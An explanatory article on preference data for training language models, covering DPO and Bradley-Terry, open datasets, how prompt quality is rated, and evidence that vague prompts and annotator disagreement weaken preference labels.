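# Does filtering low-quality prompts improve preference data for training language models?

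## What is preference data, and what counts as a low-quality prompt?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of writing gives it fluency and general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of requests with good responses teaches it to answer a request rather than continue the request's text. Many developers then add a stage in which the model learns from comparisons, called preference data. Each comparison contains a request, two responses, and a label marking the better one. Preference data helps most when there is no single correct response, as with tone, level of detail, or the quality of a story.

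Every comparison begins with a prompt, which is the user's request to the model (some datasets call it the instruction, query or input). Many prompts in open datasets came from members of the public typing into a chatbot, and some are poor, such as half a sentence, a question about a missing attachment, or two demands that contradict each other. Whether removing such prompts before training produces a better model is an empirical question, but it is hard to pin down because researchers have used "quality" to mean different properties of a prompt, and their measures do not flag the same prompts.

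### Making a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. For example, the prompt might be "Why do onions make me cry?" One response explains that a knife breaks open the onion's cells, which then release an irritant gas, and suggests chilling the onion first. Another attributes the tears to acidic juice splashing into the eye. An annotator who knows a little chemistry picks the first response, so it is recorded as chosen and the other as rejected.

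Real users supply many of the prompts. WildChat is a log of about a million conversations between the public and ChatGPT, and ShareGPT is a smaller collection that ChatGPT users volunteered. Other developers have hired people to write prompts or reused prompts from older datasets. Models can also write prompts. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model had learned from text in that format, so it wrote a plausible request. They repeated this until they had 4 million requests with responses.

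The responses nearly always come from models. For each prompt, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used responses from two different models out of a pool of 17. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead drew 64 responses per prompt from the model to be trained. It scored them with a reward model, a model trained on earlier preference pairs to give each response a numerical score, and kept the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

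To label each sample, Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare the two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero and a separate option for "neither response is valid". They dropped any sample for which anyone chose that option. Otherwise, they kept the three scores that agreed best, dropped the sample if even those were more than two points apart, and rounded the average. For example, if the scores were 2, 2, 3 and −1, they would drop the −1 and round the average of the rest, 2.33, to a label of 2. Wang and colleagues took large disagreements as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. A published dataset has therefore probably lost some of its more ambiguous prompts before anyone filters it.

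Human judgement is slow and expensive, so many developers have a strong model choose the better response instead. The labels can then be no better than the model's judgement. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, a common choice of judge, reached 86.0% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better response, and that it tends to favour responses in its own style.

### From labels to training

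To learn from a pile of such choices, one needs a rule that connects "people preferred A" with "A is better by this much". The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are scores, or rewards, for the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, a difference of 4 gives 0.98, and a difference of −2 gives 0.12. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. The chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score is the reward gap, which comes up often in work on filtering.

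One way to use the formula is to train a reward model whose scores make the recorded choices probable, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

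The derivation takes three steps, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Suppose we want a model that earns high rewards without straying far from the model we started with, the reference model π₀. The best such model π has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The symbol x stands for the prompt and y for a response; π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives y when it receives x; β is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back; and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The next step is to solve for the reward:

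r(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Then put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the awkward term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, what remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

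The two logarithms measure how much the log-probability of each response has changed since training began. Their difference, in the square brackets, is the margin. At the start, π and π₀ are the same model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15. The margin is then 20. With β = 0.1, this gives σ(2) = 0.88 and a loss of 0.13.

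The formula has no term for the quality of the prompt or for how much better the chosen response is. The first step of training therefore pushes as hard on the margin of a pair with an obvious winner as on that of a pair whose winner the annotator picked effectively at random. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) states that the data enter the optimization only through these margins. Anyone who wants poor prompts to count for less has to remove or down-weight them before training.

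### The datasets

Most of the evidence on filtering comes from a few open datasets. The sizes and origins below come mostly from Djuhera and colleagues, and the HelpSteer3 row comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Size | Origin of the prompts | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | More than seven older collections, UltraFeedback and WildChat among them | Varies by source, with no record for each pair |
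| ORPO mixture | 44,218 pairs | Open collections, especially those of Argilla, a data company | Varies by source; chosen responses had to reach a minimum score |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | Older public datasets such as FLAN, Evol-Instruct and TruthfulQA | GPT-4's scores |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Mainly ShareGPT | Human scores on five attributes |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 samples | WildChat and ShareGPT | Human comparison of the two responses |
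| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Coding problems from several sources | By construction: the rejected program contains planted bugs |
| WildChat | About 1 million conversations | The public's use of ChatGPT | None |

Unlike the other datasets, WildChat contains prompts but no preferences, so researchers who train on it have to produce the preference pairs themselves. The "ORPO" dataset is named after a training method related to DPO. Maxime Labonne assembled the mixture for that method, but people also train on it with ordinary DPO. TuluDPO, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues built to tune models based on Llama 3.1, overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback, so a result on one does not independently confirm a result on the other.

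HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 both come from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Annotators for HelpSteer3 compare responses, while those for HelpSteer2 rate each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Anyone who wants preference pairs from HelpSteer2 must therefore combine the five ratings into one score. Djuhera and colleagues take the plain mean, while Yu and colleagues use a weighted sum in which a point of correctness counts 0.8 and a point of verbosity 0.4. These two methods can give the same pair of responses opposite labels. If one response scores two points higher on correctness, the other scores three points higher on verbosity, and they tie on everything else, the plain mean favours the wordier response and the weighted sum favours the more correct one, by 1.6 to 1.2.

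Djuhera and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses in an UltraFeedback pair the same score. When that happens, the choice of the "better" response can be arbitrary.

### What can be wrong with a prompt

Yu and colleagues describe low-quality prompts as unclear, ambiguous or containing conflicting information. But in practice, people use the label for at least six kinds of prompt, which do not all need the same treatment.

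The most obvious fault is garbled or incomplete text, such as "write me a python that the list but". According to Yu and colleagues, WildChat contains a significant number of prompts that are nonsense or lack a clear question.

A prompt that lacks necessary context may still be well formed. "Make the second paragraph less formal" is a sensible request, but nobody can carry it out without the paragraph. Missing images are a common example. When Yu and colleagues had a model write new prompts, they removed those with words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", which usually refer to something that a text-only model cannot process.

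A prompt can give the model all the information it needs and still make contradictory demands. For example, it might ask for a biography of Marie Curie in at most 50 words that covers each of her discoveries in its own paragraph. Any response has to break one of the conditions, and the annotator has to decide which violation is worse.

An underspecified prompt can have several good responses but leaves out information needed to choose the better one. For example, "Recommend a laptop" doesn't specify a budget or use. One response might suggest a light laptop for a student and another a heavy one for video editing. Both may be excellent, so the person choosing between them has to guess what the user wanted.

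These four are faults in the sense that matters most for filtering, where prompt quality means how clear, specific and complete a request is. Triviality and harm do not fit that definition, though filters often remove trivial and unsafe prompts as low-quality too. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives "hi" as an example of a trivial or poorly defined prompt. "Hi" is clear, and the objection to it is that responses to it do not show which models are stronger. A request for working ransomware may also be perfectly clear. Wang and colleagues filtered out unsafe prompts and responses, which is reasonable when hired annotators have to read them, but a developer who wants a model to decline such requests gracefully may need them in the training data.

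Some problems with a preference pair come from the responses or the label rather than the prompt. In the onion example, if both responses had blamed acid juice, the pair would contain two poor responses to a good prompt. If a careless annotator had picked the wrong explanation, the pair would have a wrong label. Neither is a reason to discard the question, since new responses or a new label would repair the pair. A filter designed for wrong labels, which one might call an order check, keeps a pair only if an independent reward model also scores the chosen response higher.

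Prompt difficulty is a separate property. It is how hard it is for a given model to answer the prompt well, so it depends on the model as much as on the wording, and the same prompt can be hard for a small model and easy for a large one. These distinctions are clear in principle, but in practice a filter can remove several kinds of problem at once. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 analyse what their own filter removed, and it found noisy prompts, ambiguous prompts, unsafe prompts, and examples with the wrong response marked as better. If a model improves after such filtering, it takes further work to find out which removals caused the improvement.

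### Five prompts, tested

The distinctions earn their keep only if they sort real cases, so here are five.

A high-quality prompt can still be too hard to produce a useful preference comparison. Suppose a user pastes in a 617-digit number, says that it is the product of two large primes, and asks for the primes. The request is clear, specific and complete, and anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. But the problem is extremely hard, so most models will produce two wrong answers or two apologies, and an annotator who must choose between them will end up judging how polite they are.

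Xu and colleagues include "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?" among the examples of their machine-written prompts. The prompt is vague because it leaves unclear who is stressed, by what, and whether "you" means the model or people in general. But it is easy to answer acceptably, and if one response offers sensible advice while the other rambles, most readers will agree on which is better. The vagueness becomes a problem only when both responses are decent and make different assumptions about the user.

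The next prompt, also from Xu and colleagues' examples, looks much better. A personnel manager has salary data for 13 new hires, with a mean of $42,800 and a standard deviation of $4,200, and wants to know whether there is a statistical difference from the national average of $45,000. The usual calculation divides the $2,200 difference by the standard error, 4,200/√13 or about $1,165, to get 1.89. With 13 observations, a two-sided test requires 2.18 at the 5% level and 1.78 at the 10% level, so the difference is significant at 10% but not at 5%. One can fairly reply that 5% is the convention and that a good response would mention it, but the prompt, for all its detail, still omits the significance level that determines the answer.

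The prompt "Summarise the article below in three sentences" is missing its context if no article follows. The best response asks for the article. A response that invents an article and summarises it well is worse, but an inattentive judge may prefer it because it looks like a completed task.

The last example is the prompt "capital france", which has no verb, question mark or capital letter. A filter that scored style would reject it, but the question is easy to infer and the answer is Paris. Although the prompt is trivial and badly written, a label preferring "Paris" to "Lyon" is as reliable as a preference label can be.

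### How researchers rate prompts

Hundreds of thousands of prompts are too many to read by hand, so researchers instruct a language model, called a model judge, to rate them. A filter that relies on these ratings is text-based, meaning it selects prompts by their wording alone, before anyone has looked at a response.

The most relevant scale for preference data is Magpie's. Xu and colleagues built it to sort their own machine-written prompts, and Djuhera and colleagues later applied it to the open preference datasets. The judge gives each prompt one of five ratings based on its clarity, specificity and coherence (Djuhera and colleagues give the third as "structure"). A "very poor" prompt is unclear, vague or incoherent and lacks essential information. A "poor" prompt needs significant clarification. An "average" prompt is moderately clear but may need more information, a "good" one gives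 enough context to understand what the user wants, and an "excellent" one contains everything needed for a comprehensive response. The judge also rates difficulty from "very easy" to "very hard", after writing down what the user intends and what knowledge the task requires. A separate safety model checks for harm.

The Magpie framework makes the main distinctions, at least on paper, but one grade covers several faults. Gibberish and a polite but vague question can both be graded "very poor", and the definitions don't mention contradictory demands. The grades also depend on the judge. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen-2-7B-Instruct rate prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already rated, Qwen gave higher quality ratings. They take this as a sign that their data are good whichever model judges them, but it also means that a filter that keeps prompts rated "good" or better will keep a different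 set under a different judge.

Li and colleagues had another purpose. They wanted prompts that would separate strong models from weak ones in a test, and their tool, BenchBuilder, has a model judge check each prompt against seven criteria, with one point for each:

- specificity: a well-defined output with no ambiguity
- domain knowledge
- complexity, meaning several components or levels of depth
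- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy in the answer
- real-world application

Li and colleagues call the total a quality score, but only specificity measures the clarity of the request. Most of the other criteria measure how demanding the prompt is. The question "What is the boiling point of water at sea level, in Celsius?" deserves "excellent" for quality and "very easy" for difficulty on Magpie's scale. On the seven criteria it might earn four points, one each for specificity, technical accuracy, domain knowledge and real-world application, and Li and colleagues discarded everything below 6.

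Few prompts meet that threshold. In a sample of 75,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 17.9% a score of 6 or more. It labeled 57.3% specific and 35.0% complex. Li and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for the actual selection, and it agreed with the majority vote of three other models on 85.6% of the labels for 200 prompts. This shows that models agree with one another about these criteria, but not whether people would agree with them.

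The remaining type of filter is response-based, which means it ignores a prompt's wording and judges its quality by the responses models give to it. Yu and colleagues use the rejected response's score, its length, and the reward gap. Others have used the spread of scores across responses from several different models. These filters can catch a well-worded prompt that leads to poor responses, such as the one about salaries, but they can also reject a good prompt because of a strange response or an error by the reward model.

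### The benchmarks

Researchers test whether a filter has helped by training one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then comparing the two on standard tests, four of which appear repeatedly.

AlpacaEval 2 gives a model about 800 prompts, and a model judge compares each response with one from a fixed opponent, usually a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The result is a win rate, and the length-controlled variant corrects for judges' bias toward long responses. Arena-Hard, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built with their seven criteria, works similarly with 500 difficult prompts. The judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, which makes 1,000 judgements per model. WildBench also uses a model judge, to score models on challenging tasks from real users. The Open LLM Leaderboard instead uses tests that mostly have right or wrong answers. It has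 two averages, each the mean of six tests of skills such as factual knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following exact instructions.

Scores on benchmarks that rely on a model judge can change for reasons that have little to do with substance. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, and changed nothing else, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the same instruction lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8. A filter that happens to favour prompts with long responses could therefore raise a model's score by several points without making the model more capable.

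Arena-Hard consists of 500 prompts chosen because a model judge found them specific and demanding. If a developer selects training prompts on similar grounds and then reports a gain on Arena-Hard, the gain was measured on the kind of prompt the filter keeps. It may be real for users who write such prompts, but it is little evidence of how the model now handles terse ones like "capital france".

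## What does an underspecified prompt do to a preference label?

An underspecified prompt affects training through the label annotators give its two responses. Suppose a user asks for an email telling a client that a delivery will be late, but doesn't mention tone. One response is formal and the other casual, and they are otherwise equally good. Among people who send such requests, 60% want the formal version and 40% want the casual one, and each group scores its preferred version 2 points higher. An annotator from the same population picks the response they think is better.

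By the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator who wants formality picks the formal email with probability 0.88, and one who wants a casual tone picks it with probability 0.12. If we don't know which kind of annotator will turn up, the overall probability is:

P(formal wins) = 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.58

If the user had added "keep it formal", every annotator would have judged by the same standard and the probability would have been 0.88. Two annotators working separately would then agree 79% of the time, compared with 51% on the vague prompt, which is close to the 50% expected from random labels.

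### From the label to the update

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βm), where the margin m is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The slope of this loss with respect to m is −β(1 − σ(βm)), so training on a pair pushes its margin up with force β(1 − σ(βm)).

In the example the label can go either way, so it helps to track one quantity, d, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the formal email relative to the casual one. A label for the formal email pushes d up with force β(1 − σ(βd)). A label for the casual email pushes it down with force βσ(βd). If p is the probability of a formal label, the average push is:

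p · β(1 − σ(βd)) − (1 − p) · βσ(βd) = β(p − σ(βd))

At the start of training, d is 0 and σ(0) is 0.5, so the average push is β(p − 0.5). The update to the model's weights is the push times the gradient of d, which depends on the two emails but not on the label. The average push is 0.076β for the vague prompt and 0.381β for the clear one, so the vague prompt gives a fifth of the signal.

When both groups care equally strongly, the fraction of the signal that remains is the difference between their shares of the population, here 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%. An 80/20 split would keep 60% of the signal, and an even split would keep none, however strongly people felt.

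The loss is also greater than the drop to a fifth of the average signal suggests, because individual pushes are as large as before but cancel more often. For the average push to be two standard errors from zero, a developer would need about 3 labels on the clear version and about 170 on the vague one. Datasets rarely have more than a few labels per prompt, so the model has to learn the majority's taste from many similar prompts.

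Djuhera and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Ψ-PO, a general framework for learning from preferences that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023. It has the model maximise:

E[ Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′ | x)) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a response from the model in training, y′ is a response from a fixed source of comparisons, and p* is the probability that people prefer y to y′. Ψ can be any function that never decreases, and the last term penalises distance from the reference model with strength τ. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, setting Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)) gives the objective behind DPO. This Ψ is 0 at q = 0.5. Djuhera and colleagues argue that vague prompts produce many pairs with p* close to 0.5, which weakens the gradient.

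In the email example, Ψ is 2 for the clear prompt and 0.31 for the vague one, so by this measure the vague prompt gives about 15% as much signal. β(p − 0.5) gives a different figure because it describes the first step of training, while Ψ describes where training ends up. The average push reaches zero when σ(βd) = p, or βd = log(p / (1 − p)). Given enough labels, the model would learn to treat the formal email as 0.31 points better, although nobody in the population sees a difference of that size.

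Both arguments depend on a vague prompt producing a near-even label, which happens only if the responses differ on the point the prompt left open. Suppose both emails are formal and one gives the wrong delivery date. Annotators who wanted a casual email dislike both tones equally, so disagreement over tone doesn't affect the comparison, and the label is as reliable as one for a clear prompt. A filter based on the prompt's text can't distinguish this pair from the first one, since both have the same prompt.

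A weak preference for the formal email is also accurate if it reflects how users feel, but the pair then teaches the model less about qualities other than tone. Suppose the formal email has the wrong delivery date, and this error lowers every user's score for it by 1 point. Its chance of winning against the casual email falls from 0.58 to 0.46. If both emails had the same tone, the same error would lower that chance from 0.50 to 0.27, a drop about twice as large.

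### Whose preference wins?

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) formalizes these hidden differences. In its model, a user writes a prompt that expresses part of their intent, and the annotator infers an intent from the prompt and chooses a response that suits it. The paper defines the value of a response to a prompt as its average value over the intents that could lie behind the prompt. In the example, the formal email is better by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points on average.

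DPO and ordinary reward models do not recover this average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard preference learning combines hidden groups by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others, regardless of the margin. With only two responses, the one that wins more often comes out ahead. Suppose the 40% who want a casual email now score it 4 points higher, while the other 60% still score the formal one 2 points higher. The casual email is then better by 0.4 points on average, but annotators still choose the formal one 54% of the time. A model trained on many such labels would learn to favor the formal email, which is worse for users on average.

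Pitis and colleagues also prove that, on a vague prompt, the error in a reward model's estimated reward gap is at most the sum of two errors, one in scoring the responses once the intent is known and one in estimating how common each intent is. If a reward model scores each email correctly for each group but treats the groups as equal in size, it estimates a gap of 0 when the true average is 0.4, and all of that error is of the second kind. More labels on the same vague prompt then help only to the extent that they reveal the mix of users.

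### Three ways to get an even split

Differing intents are one explanation for a near-even label. Two others would give exactly the same 0.58.

The better response may win only 58% of the time because the two responses are nearly identical or because the annotators are careless. If everyone wants a formal email and rates one formal draft 0.31 points above another, the better draft wins 58% of the time. On a clear prompt with a 2-point gap, annotators who read properly one time in five and otherwise guess will choose the better response with probability 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.58.

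Neither the label nor the rate at which two annotators agree is therefore enough to identify the cause. Telling the cases apart requires asking the same person twice or including a control pair with an obvious answer. The table shows the results of both checks for the example, assuming that each person's intent stays fixed while their individual judgements vary as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The control pair has a 6-point gap unrelated to tone.

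| Cause of the near-even label | Two annotators agree | One annotator repeats the same choice | Annotators get the control pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing intents | 51% | 79% | Over 99% |
| Near-identical responses | 51% | 51% | Over 99% |
| Careless annotation | 51% | 51% | 60% |

Of the three, only differing intents indicate a problem with the prompt. New responses or new labels would fix the other two, so a developer who deletes every prompt with a contested label will lose some good prompts.

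### Evidence on differing intents

The most direct evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024). They used the individual annotations from MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair. They also restored the HelpSteer2 samples that the published version omits because of high disagreement. Not counting pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

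The rate of disagreement by itself says little about its cause. Four annotators who all want the same thing, and who each pick the better response with probability 0.88, would also split on 40% of pairs. So Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded what seemed to divide the annotators. They developed their categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then checked their agreement on 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common ones, apart from disputes over refusals, were:

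| Apparent source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One example of an underspecified prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one response, the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable database. The other response displayed a database's command prompt, ready for input. Both readings are valid, so the preference label depends on which one the annotator had in mind.

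Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. They inferred the causes from the text, without asking the annotators, and agreed moderately with one another (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But even if their categories are right, most of these disputes are a poor target for a prompt filter. In one of their examples of a dispute over verbosity, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. The question is clear, and although it leaves the length open, so does nearly every prompt. Underspecification in this broad sense explains a large share of disagreement. A model judge would probably flag a narrower kind, in which the task itself has two readings, and this appears in about a fifth of the disputed pairs.

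The share of prompts that count as underspecified depends on the definition. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o classify 3,580 prompts from five test sets, including Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. The model labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and 2% as ambiguous, with some prompts in more than one class. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the prompts (53%) needed more context, so a filter that removed them would discard over half of the data.

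Malaviya and colleagues then tested whether missing context causes disagreement. For each of the 1,881 prompts, models wrote follow-up questions and plausible answers. For a holiday itinerary request, for example, the answers might give a budget and preferred activities. Evaluators compared responses from two models, with either the prompt alone or the prompt and these details. If evaluators disagree because the user's intent is unstated, the details should increase agreement.

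The evidence that underspecified prompts make people disagree about labels is suggestive but weak. Three people judged each of 100 examples for each of three pairs of models, and agreement was measured as the average share of judgements that matched the majority. With only the prompt, agreement was between 66% and 71%. That is close to guessing, since three people would average 75% if they tossed coins between the two responses, and 63% if they chose at random among the two responses and a tie. Context raised agreement in all six comparisons, by 3 to 9 points, but only one gain was statistically significant. Agreement was higher, between 77% and 83%, when one response satisfied more of the stated details than the other. This fits the email example, in which stating the tone helps because one response has the right tone and the other doesn't.

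Model judges responded more strongly to context. Their agreement rose by 3 to 11 points, a significant increase in every comparison. Context also reversed their ranking of all three pairs of models, even though the responses were the same. Without context they preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%, and with context they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%. One of the other pairs was nearly tied without context. People shown the same responses did not reverse any of the three rankings. They did come to favour GPT-4o when the models writing the responses also had the context, but those responses were different. Since models produce many of the labels in open datasets, their sensitivity to unstated details matters for training as well as testing.

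Evaluators' written reasons also changed when they had context. The share based on surface features such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. This suggests that annotators who can't tell what the user wanted often judge by how the response reads, so their labels carry some information, but part of it is about the response's polish.

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which context alone determines the label. It contains more than 20,000 examples, arranged in pairs that share a prompt and two responses but have different contexts, which reverse the preference. In one pair, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context rewards nutritional and historical facts, and the other rewards attention to the food industry's economics. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and Pitis and colleagues designed them to be easy to judge once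 the context is known, so they show that labels can reverse but not how often this happens in real data. Existing models only partly used the context. After training on such examples, a 7-billion-parameter model followed context better than GPT-4 Turbo on the datasets the researchers tested.

### Do reward models learn that people disagree?

In the worked example, a well-trained reward model would reflect the disagreement by giving the two emails similar scores. In practice, this doesn't reliably happen. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each. One of them, trained on HelpSteer2's averaged ratings, scored pairs with strong disagreement more like pairs with agreement than like ties. The average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points where annotators agreed, 1.34 where they had strong preferences in opposite directions,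 and 0.86 where most of them called the pair a tie.

Combining the annotations before training is one likely reason. If three people label the vague email prompt and the dataset records only the majority's choice, the formal email wins with probability 0.61 instead of 0.58. With 101 people, the probability would be 0.94, even though the population is just as divided. But Zhang and colleagues found large gaps on disputed pairs even when they trained on every annotation separately, so majority voting can't be the whole explanation.

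Later reward models are designed to represent the split. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. This made it possible to detect hidden context in the data and reduced the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Zhang and colleagues built on this approach and trained on all the annotators' preferences. Their version was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 in AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Such a model could in principle flag underspecified prompts by the disagreement they cause among annotators, without judging their wording.

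### Evidence on similar responses and unstable judgements

Near-identical responses are common in at least some datasets. Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair in five datasets with an independent reward model called FsfairX. In HelpSteer2 the reward gaps clustered around zero, which they take to mean that most of its pairs contain responses of similar quality. In some pairs from Code-Preference-Pairs, the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one only has more comments. Improving the prompts would not make these labels more informative. However, a small gap on FsfairX doesn't prove that two responses are similar, because a reward model that had learned to average over formal and casual tastes would also give the two emails similar scores.

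Carelessness is harder to measure, because a dataset normally records what annotators chose but not how they read the text first. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) blurred the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. Its 300 annotators judged 1,000 pairs from a public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, with three people per pair. They returned to the prompt in 26% of trials and to the response they eventually chose in 38%. They also tended to skip the ends of responses, so a mistake in the last paragraph may not affect the label.

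This apparent carelessness has a mixed relationship with agreement. Annotators who reread a response agreed with others more often, as one would expect if care helps, but those who took longer or moved back and forth more between the sections agreed less often. If haste were the main cause of disagreement, slow readers should have agreed more. A likelier explanation is that hard choices slow people down and divide them, though the study is observational and can't establish this.

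Asking the same person twice would separate differing intents from the other causes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of similar items that the same annotator had scored on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the prompt and response were identical.

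Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 by probable cause. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the annotator had no real opinion and gave a number because the task required one. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 were preferences the annotator seemed to construct on the spot. For example, a neutral answer to whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it looked balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real opinion that had not yet settled. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most judgements lack a real opinion behind them.

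Inattention alone is unlikely to explain these annotators' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and type of content, and persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. This evidence doesn't rule out lapses on dull items such as greetings.

The results also apply imperfectly to preference pairs, because both datasets contain scores for single items. Someone who gives a greeting 10 on Monday and 100 on Friday may be using the scale differently, and could still prefer that greeting to a rude one every time. Comparing two items avoids this drift in how people use the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct, and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences. Their findings matter most for pairs where neither response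 is clearly better.

Vague annotator instructions can also cause disagreement that repeated judgements would not reveal. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently. In the table above, this would look the same as annotators inferring different intents from a vague prompt, but removing the prompt would not fix the instructions.

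### Do better prompts come with better responses?

Djuhera and colleagues looked for a more general link between prompt quality and the usefulness of preference data. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rate the prompts on Magpie's scale and FsfairX to score the responses. In most of the five datasets, chosen responses scored higher on average when their prompts were rated higher. They say this is, to their knowledge, the first empirical evidence that poorly written instructions may lead to worse preference training.

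Code-Preference-Pairs was an exception, with unexpectedly high scores for prompts rated "very poor". Many of these prompts contradicted themselves or left out information, but the responses still contained working code because the models had made reasonable assumptions or invented a simple example. This is evidence against deleting every low-rated prompt. In most of the dataset's pairs, the rejected program has bugs planted in it, so the label can be reliable even when the prompt is poor.

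A more basic objection to the trend is that reward scores may not be comparable across prompts. FsfairX learned from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry formula. As Pitis and colleagues note, such training determines scores only up to a constant shift. Suppose the two responses to an excellent prompt score 3 and 2, and the two responses to a poor prompt score −1 and −3. Adding 5 to every response to the poor prompt gives 4 and 2. The reward model still fits its training comparisons equally well, but the poor prompt now has the higher-scoring chosen response. Since a different constant could be added for each prompt, the training does not guarantee that a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring −1 on another.

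A reward model's scores may still be roughly comparable across prompts, even though training never required it. The model is a single network that scores every prompt's responses, without a separate constant for each prompt. If it learns that completeness and accuracy make responses win, it will probably reward those features wherever they occur. This is plausible, but it has to be checked for each reward model. Djuhera and colleagues found that average scores also rise with the difficulty of the prompt, which gives some reason for doubt. If the scores measured how well a response met the request, harder prompts would more naturally have lower ones. FsfairX may just give higher scores to text on demanding subjects.

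A better test would use a reward model trained on absolute ratings, such as HelpSteer2's scores for individual responses, because those ratings do fix the constant. Any inconsistency in how people score single items would carry over to the model, but it would make a real trend harder to see rather than create a false one, unless it varied with prompt quality.

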